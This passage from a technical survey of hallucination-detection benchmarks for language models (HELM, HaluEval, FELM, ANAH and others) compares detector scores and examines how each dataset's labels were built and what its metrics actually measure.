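The table averages the HELM results over the six models. SAPLMA is an earlier probe whose training data did not come from these models.

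| Detector | AUC, sentences | AUC, passages | Correlation, sentences | Correlation, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIND | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4, asked for yes or no | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| SAPLMA | 0.52 | 0.70 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

MIND is also much faster, adding about 0.05 seconds to a response that takes 1.5 seconds to generate, while SelfCheckGPT with NLI adds about 15 seconds.

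Su and colleagues do not say which curve their AUC refers to, but it is probably the precision-recall curve. It cannot be the ROC curve, because GPT-4's yes-or-no verdicts on sentences from Llama 2 13B chat have an AUC of 0.41 and a correlation of +0.08 with the labels, and yes-or-no verdicts with an AUROC below 0.5 always have a negative correlation. Under the precision-recall measure, a random detector scores the base rate.

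A passage counts as hallucinated if it contains any error, so hallucinated passages are more common than hallucinated sentences, and guessing gets a higher AUC on passages. This is why SAPLMA's AUC rises from 0.52 on sentences to 0.70 on passages, even though its scores are almost unrelated to the labels at either level. The same effect probably explains MIND's rise from 0.77 to 0.88, since its correlation with the labels does not change.

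Comparisons between models have the same problem. MIND's sentence-level AUC is 0.88 on GPT-J and only 0.60 on Llama 2 13B chat, but its correlations are much closer, at 0.52 and 0.43. Several detectors with almost no correlation score about 0.70 on GPT-J and 0.30 on the Llama model, which suggests that the test counted about 70% of GPT-J's sentences and 30% of the Llama model's as hallucinated. But Su and colleagues' table of labels gives 30% and 55%, so anyone using HELM should first recount the labels in the released files.

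### What one label per passage loses

A single label per passage is enough for filtering. Yang and colleagues have in mind a system that checks each answer and, if it finds any errors, retrieves documents and writes a new answer, regardless of how many errors there were.

The label is much less useful for deciding how bad an answer is. An entry with the wrong number of hockey teams and an entry that invents a person's whole life are both non-factual, and a detector gets the same credit for catching either. A detector that finds only the invented lives can score as well as one that finds only the small errors, though the two would suit different users. HELM keeps its sentence labels, so a researcher can separate these cases. PHD's annotators marked the words they thought were wrong, which would allow a similar analysis, but the main results do not use those marks.

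The any-error rule can also put nearly every passage in the same class. Fang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation via Graph-based Contextual Knowledge Triples Modeling*, applied it to WikiBio GPT-3 and found that only 12 of the 238 biographies were free of errors. A detector that flagged every biography would therefore be right 95% of the time, while the seven detectors they tested were right between 43% and 83% of the time.

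Longer passages have more chances to contain an error, so a detector could do well by measuring length alone. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Su and colleagues report how length relates to the label, but HELM's totals allow a rough estimate. The table lists 43% of HELM's sentences as hallucinated. If errors are independent, 68% of two-sentence passages and 89% of four-sentence passages would contain at least one. If half the passages had two sentences and half had four, ranking passages by sentence count would give an AUROC of about 0.66.

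The actual figure for HELM is probably lower, because errors cluster and the 128-token limit keeps the passages similar in length. In PHD, longer passages might even be less likely to contain errors, since ChatGPT may write less about the obscure subjects on which it makes the most mistakes. The texts of both datasets are public, so measuring this would take very little work, and passage-level results would be easier to trust if they were reported alongside the score of a baseline that uses only length.

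### Later work with both datasets

Fang and colleagues used PHD to test GCA, a detector that breaks a passage into simple facts and compares them with facts from ten other samples. It also removes part of each fact and checks whether a model can restore it. GCA had an F1 of 0.55 on PHD, the highest of the seven detectors tested. However, the test included only the question version of reverse validation, and the requirements version had already scored 0.59. Without the restoring step, which is close to reverse validation applied to single facts, GCA's F1 fell to 0.38. All seven detectors had an accuracy between 42% and 68%, lower than the 74% from calling every passage factual.

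They also collected passages from PHD and WikiBio GPT-3 in which the individual facts are true but the connection between them is false. One such error is the statement that Einstein won the Nobel Prize for the theory of relativity. GCA's accuracy on this set was 86%, against 68% for the next best detector. The reported F1 and accuracy are consistent only if every passage in the set contains an error, so these results don't measure false alarms.

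Srey and colleagues used HELM's sentences to test IRIS, a detector that asks a model to reason about whether a statement is true, then trains a probe using the model's stated confidence as the label. All the detectors that needed internal states took them from Llama 3.1 8B, which had not written the text. IRIS was right on 68.4% of sentences, GPT-4o on 69.6% and MIND on 54.1%. Su and colleagues had already found that MIND works less well when its training text comes from another model, so the substitute model probably explains part of MIND's poor result.

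IRIS's average also includes some weak results. It scored 69.6% on GPT-J's sentences and 68.4% on OPT's. Giving every sentence the more common label would score about 70% and 68%, based on Su and colleagues' counts.

SAPLMA did no better than chance in Su and colleagues' test, but it reached 73.6% when Srey and colleagues trained it on HELM's own labels. The two probes also scored similarly when Li and colleagues tested them across a wider range of tasks on the newer model Qwen3-8B. MIND's average AUROC was 0.74 and SAPLMA's was 0.76.

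HELM's stored activations come from models that few people now use. *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (2025) presents UniFact, which avoids this problem by storing questions and reference answers instead of finished texts. During the test, the model being studied answers the questions, the software records its internal signals, and a second model labels the answers against the references. Human annotators agreed with 97% of the second model's hallucination labels and 99% of its other labels. UniFact lets researchers test probes on any model they can run, but each model produces different texts with a different rate of hallucination, so scores from different models are not directly comparable.

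## Errors written on request (HaluEval)

In WikiBio GPT-3, PHD and HELM, models made errors without being asked to, and annotators had to find each one. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) mostly avoided that search in *HaluEval* by telling ChatGPT to write plausible wrong answers. ChatGPT wrote errors on request for 30,000 of the 35,000 samples, and the other 5,000 are ordinary ChatGPT responses with human labels. Recent papers mostly report results on the requested errors, often for question answering alone.

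### The human-labelled responses

The queries for the smaller part come from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions used to train models. ChatGPT responded to each query three times, and Li and colleagues kept the 5,000 queries whose three responses were least alike, expecting those responses to contain more hallucinations. Three annotators judged each response, and the majority decided the label. They counted content as hallucinated if it was false, unverifiable or irrelevant to the query, a broader definition than most benchmarks use. Agreement was high, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.811.

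The annotators found hallucinations in 977 responses, or 19.5%. Some are small, as in one of the paper's examples, where ChatGPT says the US Declaration of Independence was signed on July 4, 1776. This counts as an error because most of the signing took place on August 2.

Choosing queries by disagreement can select requests that have many acceptable answers. Three responses to a request for a story will differ even if none contains an error, and "story" is among the five most common topics in this part. It also drops queries to which ChatGPT gives the same wrong answer every time, so it probably leaves out many of the errors that comparing samples cannot detect.

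### One question through the pipeline

The requested errors cover three tasks, with 10,000 items each. The question-answering items start from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining several facts. One of them asks which political party the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972 belonged to. The right answer is "Conservative". ChatGPT turned this into a test item as follows:

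1. ChatGPT received the question, the right answer and some supporting text. The prompt asked for an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect" and is at most about five words longer than the right one. It also described four ways of going wrong, with examples.
2. ChatGPT did the same task again, but this time the instructions came in stages over a conversation. This gave a second wrong answer.
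3. ChatGPT then received both wrong answers and a prompt to pick the correct one. The examples in this prompt paired a right answer with a wrong one, so ChatGPT was likely to pick whichever candidate looked more like a right answer. The answer that survived was "Labour Party".

The instructions differed by task:

| Task | Source of the items | Ways of going wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | HotpotQA | Contradict the supporting text; misunderstand the question; answer too generally or too specifically; draw a conclusion that the text does not support |
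| Dialogue | OpenDialKG | Replace a name with a very similar one, with a dissimilar one, or with one of a different type |
| Summarisation | CNN/Daily Mail | Add true information that is not in the document; add false information; contradict the document |

In a dialogue example, a user asks who directed *The Dark Knight*, and the wrong reply names Steven Spielberg instead of Christopher Nolan.

ChatGPT alone chose each surviving error from only two candidates, although Li and colleagues describe these errors as the most plausible and difficult ones. They then tested ChatGPT, among other models. The benchmark is probably harder for ChatGPT than for another model of similar ability, because ChatGPT chose the errors it judged more convincing.

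### What the detector sees

In the original test, Li and colleagues gave a model only one output per item, either the right or the wrong one, chosen at random, and asked whether it contained a hallucination, yes or no. For the Royal Spa Centre question, the model would receive either "Conservative" or "Labour Party". Marín later found that simple text similarity identifies the wrong answer in 88–97% of pairs, but this is a different test because it uses both answers.

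Li and colleagues also tried giving ChatGPT the correct output for contrast. This did not help, and its accuracy on questions fell from 62.6% to 49.2%.

The original prompts for questions and dialogue leave out the supporting text, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training. These two tasks therefore test the detection of factual errors. The summarisation prompt includes the document, so it tests faithfulness. Later researchers have often supplied the supporting text for the questions too, which makes the task easier and changes what it measures. All three prompts also describe the kinds of error to look for and give examples, guidance that a detector in ordinary use would not have.

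### The original results

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of some of the eleven models that Li and colleagues tested. The top row is a baseline calculated from the share of hallucinated items.

| Model | Questions | Dialogue | Summaries | Human-labelled responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 50 | 50 | 50 | 80.5 |
| ChatGPT | 62.6 | 72.4 | 58.5 | 79.4 |
| Claude 2 | 69.8 | 64.7 | 57.8 | 75.0 |
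| text-davinci-002 | 60.1 | 60.8 | 47.8 | 80.4 |
| GPT-3 | 49.2 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 72.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 49.6 | 44.0 | 49.6 | 20.5 |
| Alpaca 7B | 6.7 | 17.6 | 20.6 | 9.5 |

None of the eleven models beat the baseline on the human-labelled responses, even though the highest scores in the table are there. Llama 2's 20.5% is about what a model would get by flagging every response. Alpaca's scores are far too low to come from guessing. It probably often failed to answer yes or no, and the test counted those replies as mistakes. In a later comparison of prompts, Li and colleagues give a second figure for ChatGPT on the human-labelled responses, 86.2%, and do not explain the difference.

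ChatGPT tended to make opposite mistakes on different tasks, which its accuracy scores don't show. On questions, 3,109 of its roughly 3,740 mistakes were wrong answers that it accepted. On summaries, 3,868 of about 4,150 were wrong summaries that it accepted. On dialogue, only 891 of 2,760 mistakes were of this kind, and the rest were correct replies that it rejected.

Giving ChatGPT relevant facts from Wikipedia raised its accuracy on questions to 76.8%, but it barely helped on dialogue. Asking it to reason before answering lowered its accuracy on questions by three points and raised it on summaries by nearly three.

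### Recent scores

Detectors now do much better, particularly when trained on part of HaluEval. The table shows accuracy on the question-answering items. The tests used different prompts and different selections of items, so small gaps between scores mean little.

| Detector | Supporting text | Accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (2023) | none | 62.6% | Li and colleagues |
| ChatGPT (2023) | retrieved from Wikipedia | 76.8% | Li and colleagues |
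| Claude Sonnet 3.5, prompted | supplied | 81.5% | Chen and colleagues |
| DeBERTa-v3, trained on HaluEval | supplied | 96.7% | Chundru and Biswas |
| Mistral 7B, trained on HaluEval | supplied | 99.6% | Chen and colleagues |

*From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026) reports about 83% on HaluEval for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, close to Claude Sonnet 3.5's result. The trained detectors therefore beat the much larger prompted models by a wide margin on questions.

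The DeBERTa result comes from *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Chundru and Biswas, 2026). A single small classifier, trained on all three tasks, had an F1 of 0.97 on questions, 0.96 on summaries and 0.82 on dialogue. The F1 for summaries is doubtful because the classifier's accuracy on them was 94%. If half of the summaries are hallucinated, as the paper says, that accuracy allows an F1 of at most 0.943.

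Chundru and Biswas then removed the supporting text from the test items. The F1 on summaries fell to 0.73, as expected if the classifier had been comparing each summary with its document. On questions, it fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. They suggest that many wrong answers contain implausible names or numbers that are noticeable from the question alone. This is hard to reconcile with the original results, in which ChatGPT, a far more knowledgeable model, also saw only the question and answer but was right only 62.6% of the time. More likely, the classifier learned to recognise how ChatGPT writes when told to be wrong. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims with evidence from research abstracts, the same classifier had an AUROC of 0.515, barely above chance.

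HaluEval also appears in rankings of general-purpose models. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) uses it as one of seven tests behind a hallucination score and describes it as checking whether a model's conversational outputs are supported by evidence. In the original test, however, a model judges text that ChatGPT wrote, so the test measures how well the model detects hallucinations rather than how often it produces them.

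### The case for induced errors

The best argument for asking a model to write errors is that it produces many examples. For the human-labelled part of HaluEval, annotators made 15,000 individual judgments and identified 977 hallucinated responses. The automatic procedure produced 30,000 wrong outputs without annotators.

The number of examples matters most when a dataset is used for training. Chundru and Biswas's classifier had an F1 of 0.01 with 2,100 training examples, 0.70 with 5,300, and above 0.9 with all 21,000. WikiBio GPT-3 and PHD are far too small to train such a classifier from scratch.

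The method also balances the classes, because every wrong output in HaluEval has a correct counterpart for the same question, conversation or document. A detector therefore cannot do well by learning which subjects models often get wrong, as it could in PHD.

Li and colleagues also wanted to control the types of error, but their method did this less well. They list 8,330 of the 10,000 dialogue errors under a single type, replacing a name with a very similar one. Their counts for summaries contradict each other. In one table they list 2,614 summaries of the first type, but in another they report that ChatGPT failed to recognise 3,106 of them. Anyone comparing detectors by error type would need to recount the types first.

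A sensible compromise is to train detectors on induced errors and test them on human-labelled data. Accurate labels matter more in testing, because a wrong test label makes the reported score wrong, while a wrong training label may only make the detector somewhat worse. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained their detectors on about 90,000 synthetic samples covering 11 categories of hallucination, and annotated a separate set of 2,248 samples for testing.

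### Two ways the labels can be wrong

HaluEval's labels record what ChatGPT was told to write, which may not be what it wrote. Chen and colleagues point out that a model may fail to follow an instruction to hallucinate, so a correct output gets labeled "hallucinated", and that the supposedly correct outputs may also contain errors. They do not measure how often either happens. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the samples depends on how well ChatGPT followed a complex instruction, and that the samples still need quality control. They do not report a human check of the 30,000 requested errors.

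The instructions make some mislabelling likely. One of the four ways to get a question wrong is to answer too generally or too specifically, and Li and colleagues count 5,102 of the 10,000 wrong answers as this type. An answer can be too general and still be true. If ChatGPT had replied that the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre belonged to "a British political party", the answer would be unhelpful but not false or unsupported. HaluEval would still count a detector as wrong for accepting it.

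Both problems appear in an example that Li and colleagues put in their summarisation prompts. The document is a news story about a neglected chameleon that was found in Marl Park and later had to be put down. The "right" summary says that the animal was found in Cardiff Bay, but the document never mentions Cardiff. The "hallucinated" summary says that a chameleon found in a Cardiff park was put down after its owners neglected and abandoned it. Its only unsupported parts are Cardiff and the certainty about the owners, whose involvement an inspector in the story calls a possibility. A careful annotator might well give both summaries the same label. ChatGPT used this example as a model for the summaries it wrote, though the example itself is not a test item.

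The near-perfect scores of trained detectors, such as 99.6% accuracy, don't rule out a large number of wrong labels, because the detectors may have learned to recognise text written on request. Such a detector would agree with the label even when ChatGPT had accidentally written something true, because the request determines both the label and the style. These wrong labels would therefore not limit the detector's accuracy as random labelling mistakes would.

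A prompted judge is more informative than a trained detector because it has not learned from the labels. Claude Sonnet 3.5's precision and recall in Chen and colleagues' test imply that it missed about 13% of the wrong answers and flagged about 24% of the right ones. Either the judge was too strict or the supplied passages do not fully support many of HotpotQA's answers. People could read a few hundred of these disputed items with little effort, which would show how much of the gap between prompted and trained detectors comes from the labels.

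The same doubt applies when researchers use a HaluEval detector to measure progress. Chundru and Biswas trained a small language model to prefer HaluEval's right outputs to its wrong ones. According to their detector, the model's hallucination rate fell from 85.5% to 37.7%. They note that the detector and the training data both came from HaluEval, so this was not an independent test. The model may have improved its score partly by learning to write in the style of the right outputs.

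### HADES, HaluBench and FAVA

HADES, a dataset from 2022, avoids part of the labelling problem by having people check the text after it is changed. Its builders replaced some of the words in passages from English Wikipedia and asked crowd workers whether the result contained a hallucination. Workers could therefore report when a replacement left a statement true. The dataset has about 11,000 instances and tests detection at the level of single words and phrases, without a reference text. Only the replacements came from a model, although Chen and colleagues describe the underlying text as model-generated. A detector tested on HADES therefore has to find a few odd words in human prose, which is quite different from checking an answer that a model wrote in full.

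HaluBench, which Ravi and colleagues released in 2024, contains both induced and natural errors. A language model produced induced errors by altering correct answers from existing datasets, including FinanceBench, DROP, CovidQA and PubMedQA, so that the source passage no longer supported them. HaluBench also includes items from HaluEval, and it takes natural errors from RAGTruth, so its overall score combines results on both kinds of error.

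Some altered answers are hard to detect. *From Detection to Diagnosis* reports that GPT-4.1's accuracy on sets drawn from the same four sources was 91% for CovidQA and 88% for PubMedQA, but 67% for DROP and 63% for FinanceBench. Many questions in DROP and FinanceBench require arithmetic, so the detector may have to redo the calculation to notice a wrong figure.

FAVA is easy to misclassify because Mishra and colleagues (2024) used both kinds of data. They inserted errors into text to train a detector, also called FAVA. To test it, they had people annotate ordinary outputs from several language models, marking the location and type of each error. This test set, FavaBench, is the benchmark, and its errors are natural, so Chen and colleagues list it as organic, with human-verified labels.

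## Answers in several subjects labelled by sentence or segment (FELM and ANAH)

FELM and ANAH contain mistakes that models made while answering questions, whereas HaluEval contains errors that models were asked to make. FELM covers five subject areas, including mathematics, and labels each error by type. ANAH gives each sentence one of four labels and provides the passage used to judge it and, where needed, a correction.

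### FELM's five areas

Most earlier factuality benchmarks covered a single task or subject. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *FELM*, collected ChatGPT's answers in five areas:

| Area | Main sources of prompts |
|---|---|
| World knowledge | TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), Quora |
| Science and technology | Quora, exam questions from the MMLU benchmark |
| Writing and recommendation | ChatGPT, working from the researchers' examples |
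| Reasoning | GSM8K (school arithmetic problems in words) |
| Mathematics | MATH (algebra, counting and probability) |

Most of the reasoning and mathematics prompts are ones that text-davinci-003, the model behind WikiBio GPT-3, had answered incorrectly. The researchers also took prompts from public collections of ChatGPT's failures. ChatGPT answered every prompt without worked examples, so the errors are natural. Because of how the prompts were chosen, however, the frequency of errors is a poor guide to how often ChatGPT is wrong in ordinary use.

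### Cutting answers into segments

FELM labels answers by segment. In most areas, each segment is a sentence, and standard software split the text. Such software handles the lists and symbols in mathematics and recommendation answers badly, so ChatGPT divided those, with instructions to produce self-contained segments that add up to the original text. These segments could be a sentence, a list item with its description or a whole procedure for solving a problem.

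Chen, Zhao and colleagues accept that there is no single best way to divide an answer, and point out that a detector can work on smaller units and convert its results to segments. The division still affects the score, because an error in one of three solution steps makes all three wrong if they form one segment, but may make only one segment wrong if they are separate. Belikova and Rykov give an example in which the same detector output scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the labels and metric apply to characters, words, entities or sentences.

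In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), annotators mark the hallucinated words, and a sentence counts as hallucinated if it contains any of them. Researchers can therefore divide the text differently without labelling it again, which they can't do with FELM because its labels don't show where in a segment the error is.

### Error types, references and agreement

Trials with crowd workers gave poor results, so six expert annotators, including some of the authors, labelled FELM. Two of them judged each answer and discussed any disagreement with a reviewer, and another reviewer then checked all the data. For each wrong segment, they explained the mistake and chose one of four types:

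- A knowledge error is false or inaccurate information.
- A reasoning error is faulty logic or calculation. All errors in the mathematics and reasoning areas have this type.
- An irrelevant segment does not fit the prompt. When asked for online Python courses, ChatGPT recommended *Python Crash Course*, which is a book.
- A fooled error accepts a false premise. ChatGPT told one user not to worry that New Year's Day 2023 fell on Friday the 13th.

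FELM treats irrelevance as a type of error, so a segment can be true and still count as wrong. Annotators saved links to the web pages they used, except in mathematics and reasoning.

The share of wrong segments in the table below is calculated from the paper's counts. The last column estimates kappa by assuming that each annotator flagged the same share of segments as were labelled wrong in the final data.

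| Area | Answers | Segments | Wrong segments | Answers with an error | Raw agreement | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 184 | 532 | 27.6% | 46.2% | 81.5% | 0.54 |
| Science and technology | 125 | 683 | 14.8% | 31.2% | 87.7% | 0.51 |
| Writing and recommendation | 136 | 1,586 | 16.8% | 34.6% | 96.6% | 0.88 |
| Reasoning | 208 | 1,025 | 14.4% | 22.6% | 94.5% | 0.78 |
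| Mathematics | 194 | 599 | 20.4% | 33.0% | 94.2% | 0.82 |
| All | 847 | 4,425 | 17.7% | 33.3% | 91.3% | 0.70 |

The paper's text gives smaller totals, 817 answers and 3,948 segments, which may come from an earlier version of the dataset. The larger totals match the sums of the counts for the five areas.

The annotators agreed least on world knowledge and science, where they had to find evidence and decide whether to trust it.

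FELM also has little data in each area. Science has 101 wrong segments, in 39 answers. Writing and recommendation has 267, but they come from only 47 answers, almost six per answer.

### A valid step after a wrong one

Labels for mathematics raise a problem that biographies mostly avoid. Suppose a baker makes 6 trays of 12 rolls, sells 20 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 4. How many bags does the baker fill? A model answers in three steps:

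| Step | Is it true of the problem? | Does it follow from the steps before? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The baker makes 6 × 12 = 72 rolls. | Yes | Yes |
| 2. After the sale, 72 − 20 = 48 rolls are left. | No (52) | No |
| 3. The remaining 48 rolls fill 48 ÷ 4 = 12 bags. | No (13) | Yes |

Step three is wrong if judged on factual accuracy, because the baker fills 13 bags, but correct if judged on reasoning, because 48 rolls would fill 12 bags and the only mistake was in the subtraction.

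The choice between reasoning and factual labels changes which detector scores higher. A detector that flags only step two has an F1 of 1 under reasoning labels and 0.67 under factual labels. A detector that flags steps two and three has an F1 of 0.67 under reasoning labels and 1 under factual labels. The reasoning label is more useful to someone who wants to correct the solution, because it identifies the step that needs fixing, while the factual label is safer for someone who reads only the last line.

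Chen, Zhao and colleagues do not say which rule their annotators followed. The annotators seem to have often marked later steps too, since the 47 wrong answers in the reasoning area contain 148 wrong segments, about three each, although some answers may contain several separate mistakes. If later steps are marked, step three would be recorded as a "reasoning error" even though its reasoning is valid. Anyone using FELM to test whether a detector finds the source of a mistake would need to relabel these two areas.

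### Detectors on FELM

Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the open model Vicuna-33B as judges. Each judged the segments under four conditions: with no aid, after writing out its reasoning, with the annotators' links, and with passages from the linked pages. The table gives GPT-4's F1 on segments next to the F1 of flagging every segment, which is calculated from the base rates above.

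| Area | Flagging everything | GPT-4 alone | With reasoning | With links | With passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Science and technology | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Writing and recommendation | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Reasoning | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.64 | none | none |
| Mathematics | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.38 | none | none |
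| All | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

The overall figures for links and passages include GPT-4's unaided results for reasoning and mathematics, so they understate how much evidence helped in the subjects where it was available.

In three of the five areas, GPT-4 alone had a lower F1 than flagging every segment. It flagged too few segments, finding only 24% of the wrong ones, though 64% of its flags were right. Writing out its reasoning helped on word problems but not in mathematics.

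Detectors would probably gain less from evidence in practice, because here the annotators had already found the right pages. Even a page's address can reveal the answer. When asked for the first woman to receive a PhD in computer science, ChatGPT named Barbara Liskov, but the annotator's link leads to the Wikipedia article on Mary Kenneth Keller, whose name is in the address. This may explain why links alone helped GPT-4 nearly as much as passages did.

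ChatGPT found only 3% of the wrong segments unaided and 10% when given passages. The researchers suggest that it struggled because the errors were its own. Vicuna found 73%, but its balanced accuracy was 50.6%, about the same as guessing. Vicuna's best version still ranks second on FELM's web page, *Benchmarking Factuality Evaluation* (2023), with an F1 of 32.5 compared with ChatGPT's 25.5. Their balanced accuracies are almost equal, at 56.5% and 55.9%, so most of Vicuna's lead comes from flagging more segments.

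Splitting segments into atomic claims before judging them helped ChatGPT but made GPT-4 slightly worse. The researchers did not try it on mathematics or reasoning, where a step often makes no sense without the one before.

### ANAH: four labels, a reference and a correction

*ANAH* (Ji, Gu and colleagues, 2024) is a larger dataset in English and Chinese, with 12,188 labelled sentences from 4,398 answers. Its questions cover people, events, places and things, and each has an answer in a reference document from Wikipedia, Baidu Baike or Encyclopedia Britannica. The labels therefore measure faithfulness to that document.

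GPT-3.5 answered each question with access to the document, and an early version of InternLM-7B, an open model, answered without it. InternLM's mistakes are elicited errors, because the researchers withheld the document to get lower-quality answers.

An answer about Omar Khayyam's mathematics shows all four labels:

| Sentence (shortened) | Label | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| He was a mathematician and poet known for algebra and geometry. | No hallucination | none |
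| He wrote "Treatise on the Circumference of a Circle". | Contradictory | Change the title to "On the division of a quadrant of a circle" |
| He worked on the theory of numbers and helped develop the decimal system. | Unverifiable | Delete the part about the decimal system |
| I hope my reply is helpful. | No fact | none |

The first three sentences also have a reference fragment, the words in the document that the annotator used to judge them. A reader can check the label against the fragment without searching the whole document. Unlike the label, the correction shows which part of the sentence is wrong.

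The labels "contradictory" and "unverifiable" can be hard to tell apart, even in this example. The document lists three titles that Khayyam's surviving works "include". It doesn't mention the treatise or rule it out, so "unverifiable" is arguably the better label.

### GPT-4's part in the labels

Detailed labels take a long time to write. Ji and colleagues put the work at about 20 minutes per answer for each annotator, so a single pass over the dataset would take nearly 1,500 hours. To save time, they had GPT-4 write a draft:

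1. Search software selects the part of the document most relevant to the sentence.
2. GPT-4 picks the reference fragment, chooses a label and suggests a correction. If the search missed the evidence, GPT-4 tries again with six times as much text.
3. An annotator corrects the draft, and a more experienced annotator reviews it.
4. Language-processing experts check the result. They accepted 85% of the work, and annotators redid the rest.

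GPT-4's labels matched the final ones 87% of the time. The match was 90% for "no hallucination", 84% for "contradictory" and 76% for "unverifiable", but only 29% for "no fact". These figures probably overstate GPT-4's accuracy, because the annotators started from its drafts. *ANAH-v2* (Gu, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, acknowledges that people tend to leave such drafts unchanged. Ji and colleagues do not report how often two people working independently agreed, which would be a better guide to the labels' reliability.

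### Does one error lead to another?

The error rate depends heavily on which model wrote the answer:

| Answers | No hallucination | Contradictory | Unverifiable | No fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, GPT-3.5 with document | 89.9% | 3.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| English, InternLM without document | 41.3% | 24.1% | 32.9% | 1.7% |
| Chinese, GPT-3.5 with document | 74.9% | 8.0% | 16.1% | 1.1% |
| Chinese, InternLM without document | 31.8% | 28.1% | 35.9% | 4.3% |

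The paper's text says that answers written with the document contain more hallucinations, but its figures show the opposite. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the document, because the models differ too.

Ji and colleagues report how often a sentence is hallucinated, depending on whether an earlier sentence in the answer was. In English, the rate is 58.5% after an earlier hallucination and 14.6% without one. In Chinese, the figures are 52.5% and 17.2%. They conclude that hallucinations accumulate over an answer. They do not give error rates by sentence position.

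Much of this gap would appear even if no error ever caused another. An early error is a strong sign that InternLM wrote the answer, and InternLM makes more errors throughout. Suppose that each model wrote half of the English answers, and that errors are independent within each model's answers. The rates of hallucinated sentences are 8.8% for GPT-3.5 and 57.0% for InternLM, so the chance of an error in the second sentence after one in the first is:

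$$\frac{0.088^2 + 0.570^2}{0.088 + 0.570} \approx 0.51$$

After a correct first sentence, the chance is about 0.24. The mixture of models alone therefore produces a gap of about 26 points, more than half of the 44 points observed. Differences in difficulty between questions would add to it. Errors may still build on one another, as they did in the snowballing experiments of Zhang and colleagues, but showing this here would require comparing answers that a single model gave to questions of similar difficulty.

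### Detectors on ANAH

On ANAH, a detector receives the question, the document and one sentence, and chooses one of the four labels. The baseline is calculated from the counts for the test set.

| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.9% |
| Always answering "no hallucination" | 56.9% |
| InternLM2-20B, prompted | 63.2% |
| InternLM2-20B, trained on ANAH | 81.0% |
| GPT-4 | 87.0% |
| ANAH-v2 (7B), trained on the extended dataset | 89.6% |

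Many of the prompted open models scored below 15%, mostly because they failed to follow the instructions. Gu and colleagues recognise that GPT-4 has an unfair advantage in the wording of references and corrections, so they prefer accuracy as a measure. But accuracy has the same bias, because GPT-4 also drafted the labels.

If "contradictory" and "unverifiable" both count as hallucinated, the published counts show that the trained 20B model found 78% of the hallucinated sentences, and 85% of the sentences it flagged were hallucinated. It had more trouble with the finer labels, recognising only 100 of 181 contradictory sentences and labelling 32 as unverifiable and 49 as correct. Without the document, its accuracy on all four labels fell to about 60%, little better than the baseline.

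ANAH-v2 is both a detector and a larger dataset. Gu and colleagues trained a model on ANAH, used it to label answers from 13 more models, retrained it on the result and repeated the process with more topics. The final dataset has 822,520 sentences. A model whose training started from GPT-4's drafts produced nearly all the labels, so systematic mistakes in those drafts could have spread through the dataset.

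### Sentences with no checkable fact

FELM has no separate label for sentences that state no fact, such as "I hope my reply is helpful", so they would count as correct. ANAH labels them "no fact", so they can be left out of the hallucination rate. Two of the four sentences about Khayyam are hallucinated, which gives a rate of 50%, but leaving out the one that states no fact raises the rate to 67%.

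Later work often loses this advantage. Gu and colleagues count "no fact" sentences as not hallucinated when they calculate a model's hallucination rate. Bang and colleagues describe the same kind of measure, the share of all sentences that the ANAH-v2 detector labels as hallucinated. Adding polite remarks to a model's answers could therefore lower its rate. Dividing by the number of sentences that state a fact would prevent this.

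The category is also hard to apply. It covers about 2% of ANAH's sentences, and the trained 20B model recognised 10 of the 28 such sentences in the test set. GPT-4 often used it for sentences that summarise or contain unclear references, although such sentences can state facts.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

FELM is still difficult for detectors. In *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025) tested FINCH-ZK, a form of sample comparison that uses several models and rewords the prompt for each sample. Its F1 on sentences was 0.49, compared with 0.47 for SelfCheckGPT. The reported improvement of up to 39% is relative to GPT-4's unaided result from 2023. A version in which Claude 4 Sonnet judged all the sentences of an answer together reached 0.56. This version found 87% of the wrong sentences, but fewer than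 half of the sentences it flagged were actually wrong.

*Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) scores an answer by the pair of neighbouring words to which the model gave the lowest average probability. Because this method gives one score per answer, the paper also reduces FELM's segment labels to one label per answer. Wilson and Akrout keep the segment labels but describe the dataset as covering mathematics, science and logic. Almost half of the segments come from FELM's other two subject areas, so an overall score does not mainly measure technical reasoning.

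ANAH has become a source of both test and training data. *JointCQ* (2025) presents a detector that generates claims and search queries, and uses 500 question-answer pairs in each language to test detection in both sentences and whole answers. *Mask-DPO* (2025) uses sentence labels to train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The model learns only from the correct sentences in the better answer and the incorrect ones in the worse. With one label per answer, training would also reward the false sentences in the better answer and discourage the true ones in the worse.

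## Answers checked against supplied documents (RAGTruth and TRIVIA+)

ANAH's annotators compared every sentence with a document, but one of the two models that wrote the answers was not given that document. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds passages relevant to a user's request and gives both to a language model. The model should base its answer on the passages, but it sometimes contradicts them or adds claims they do not support.

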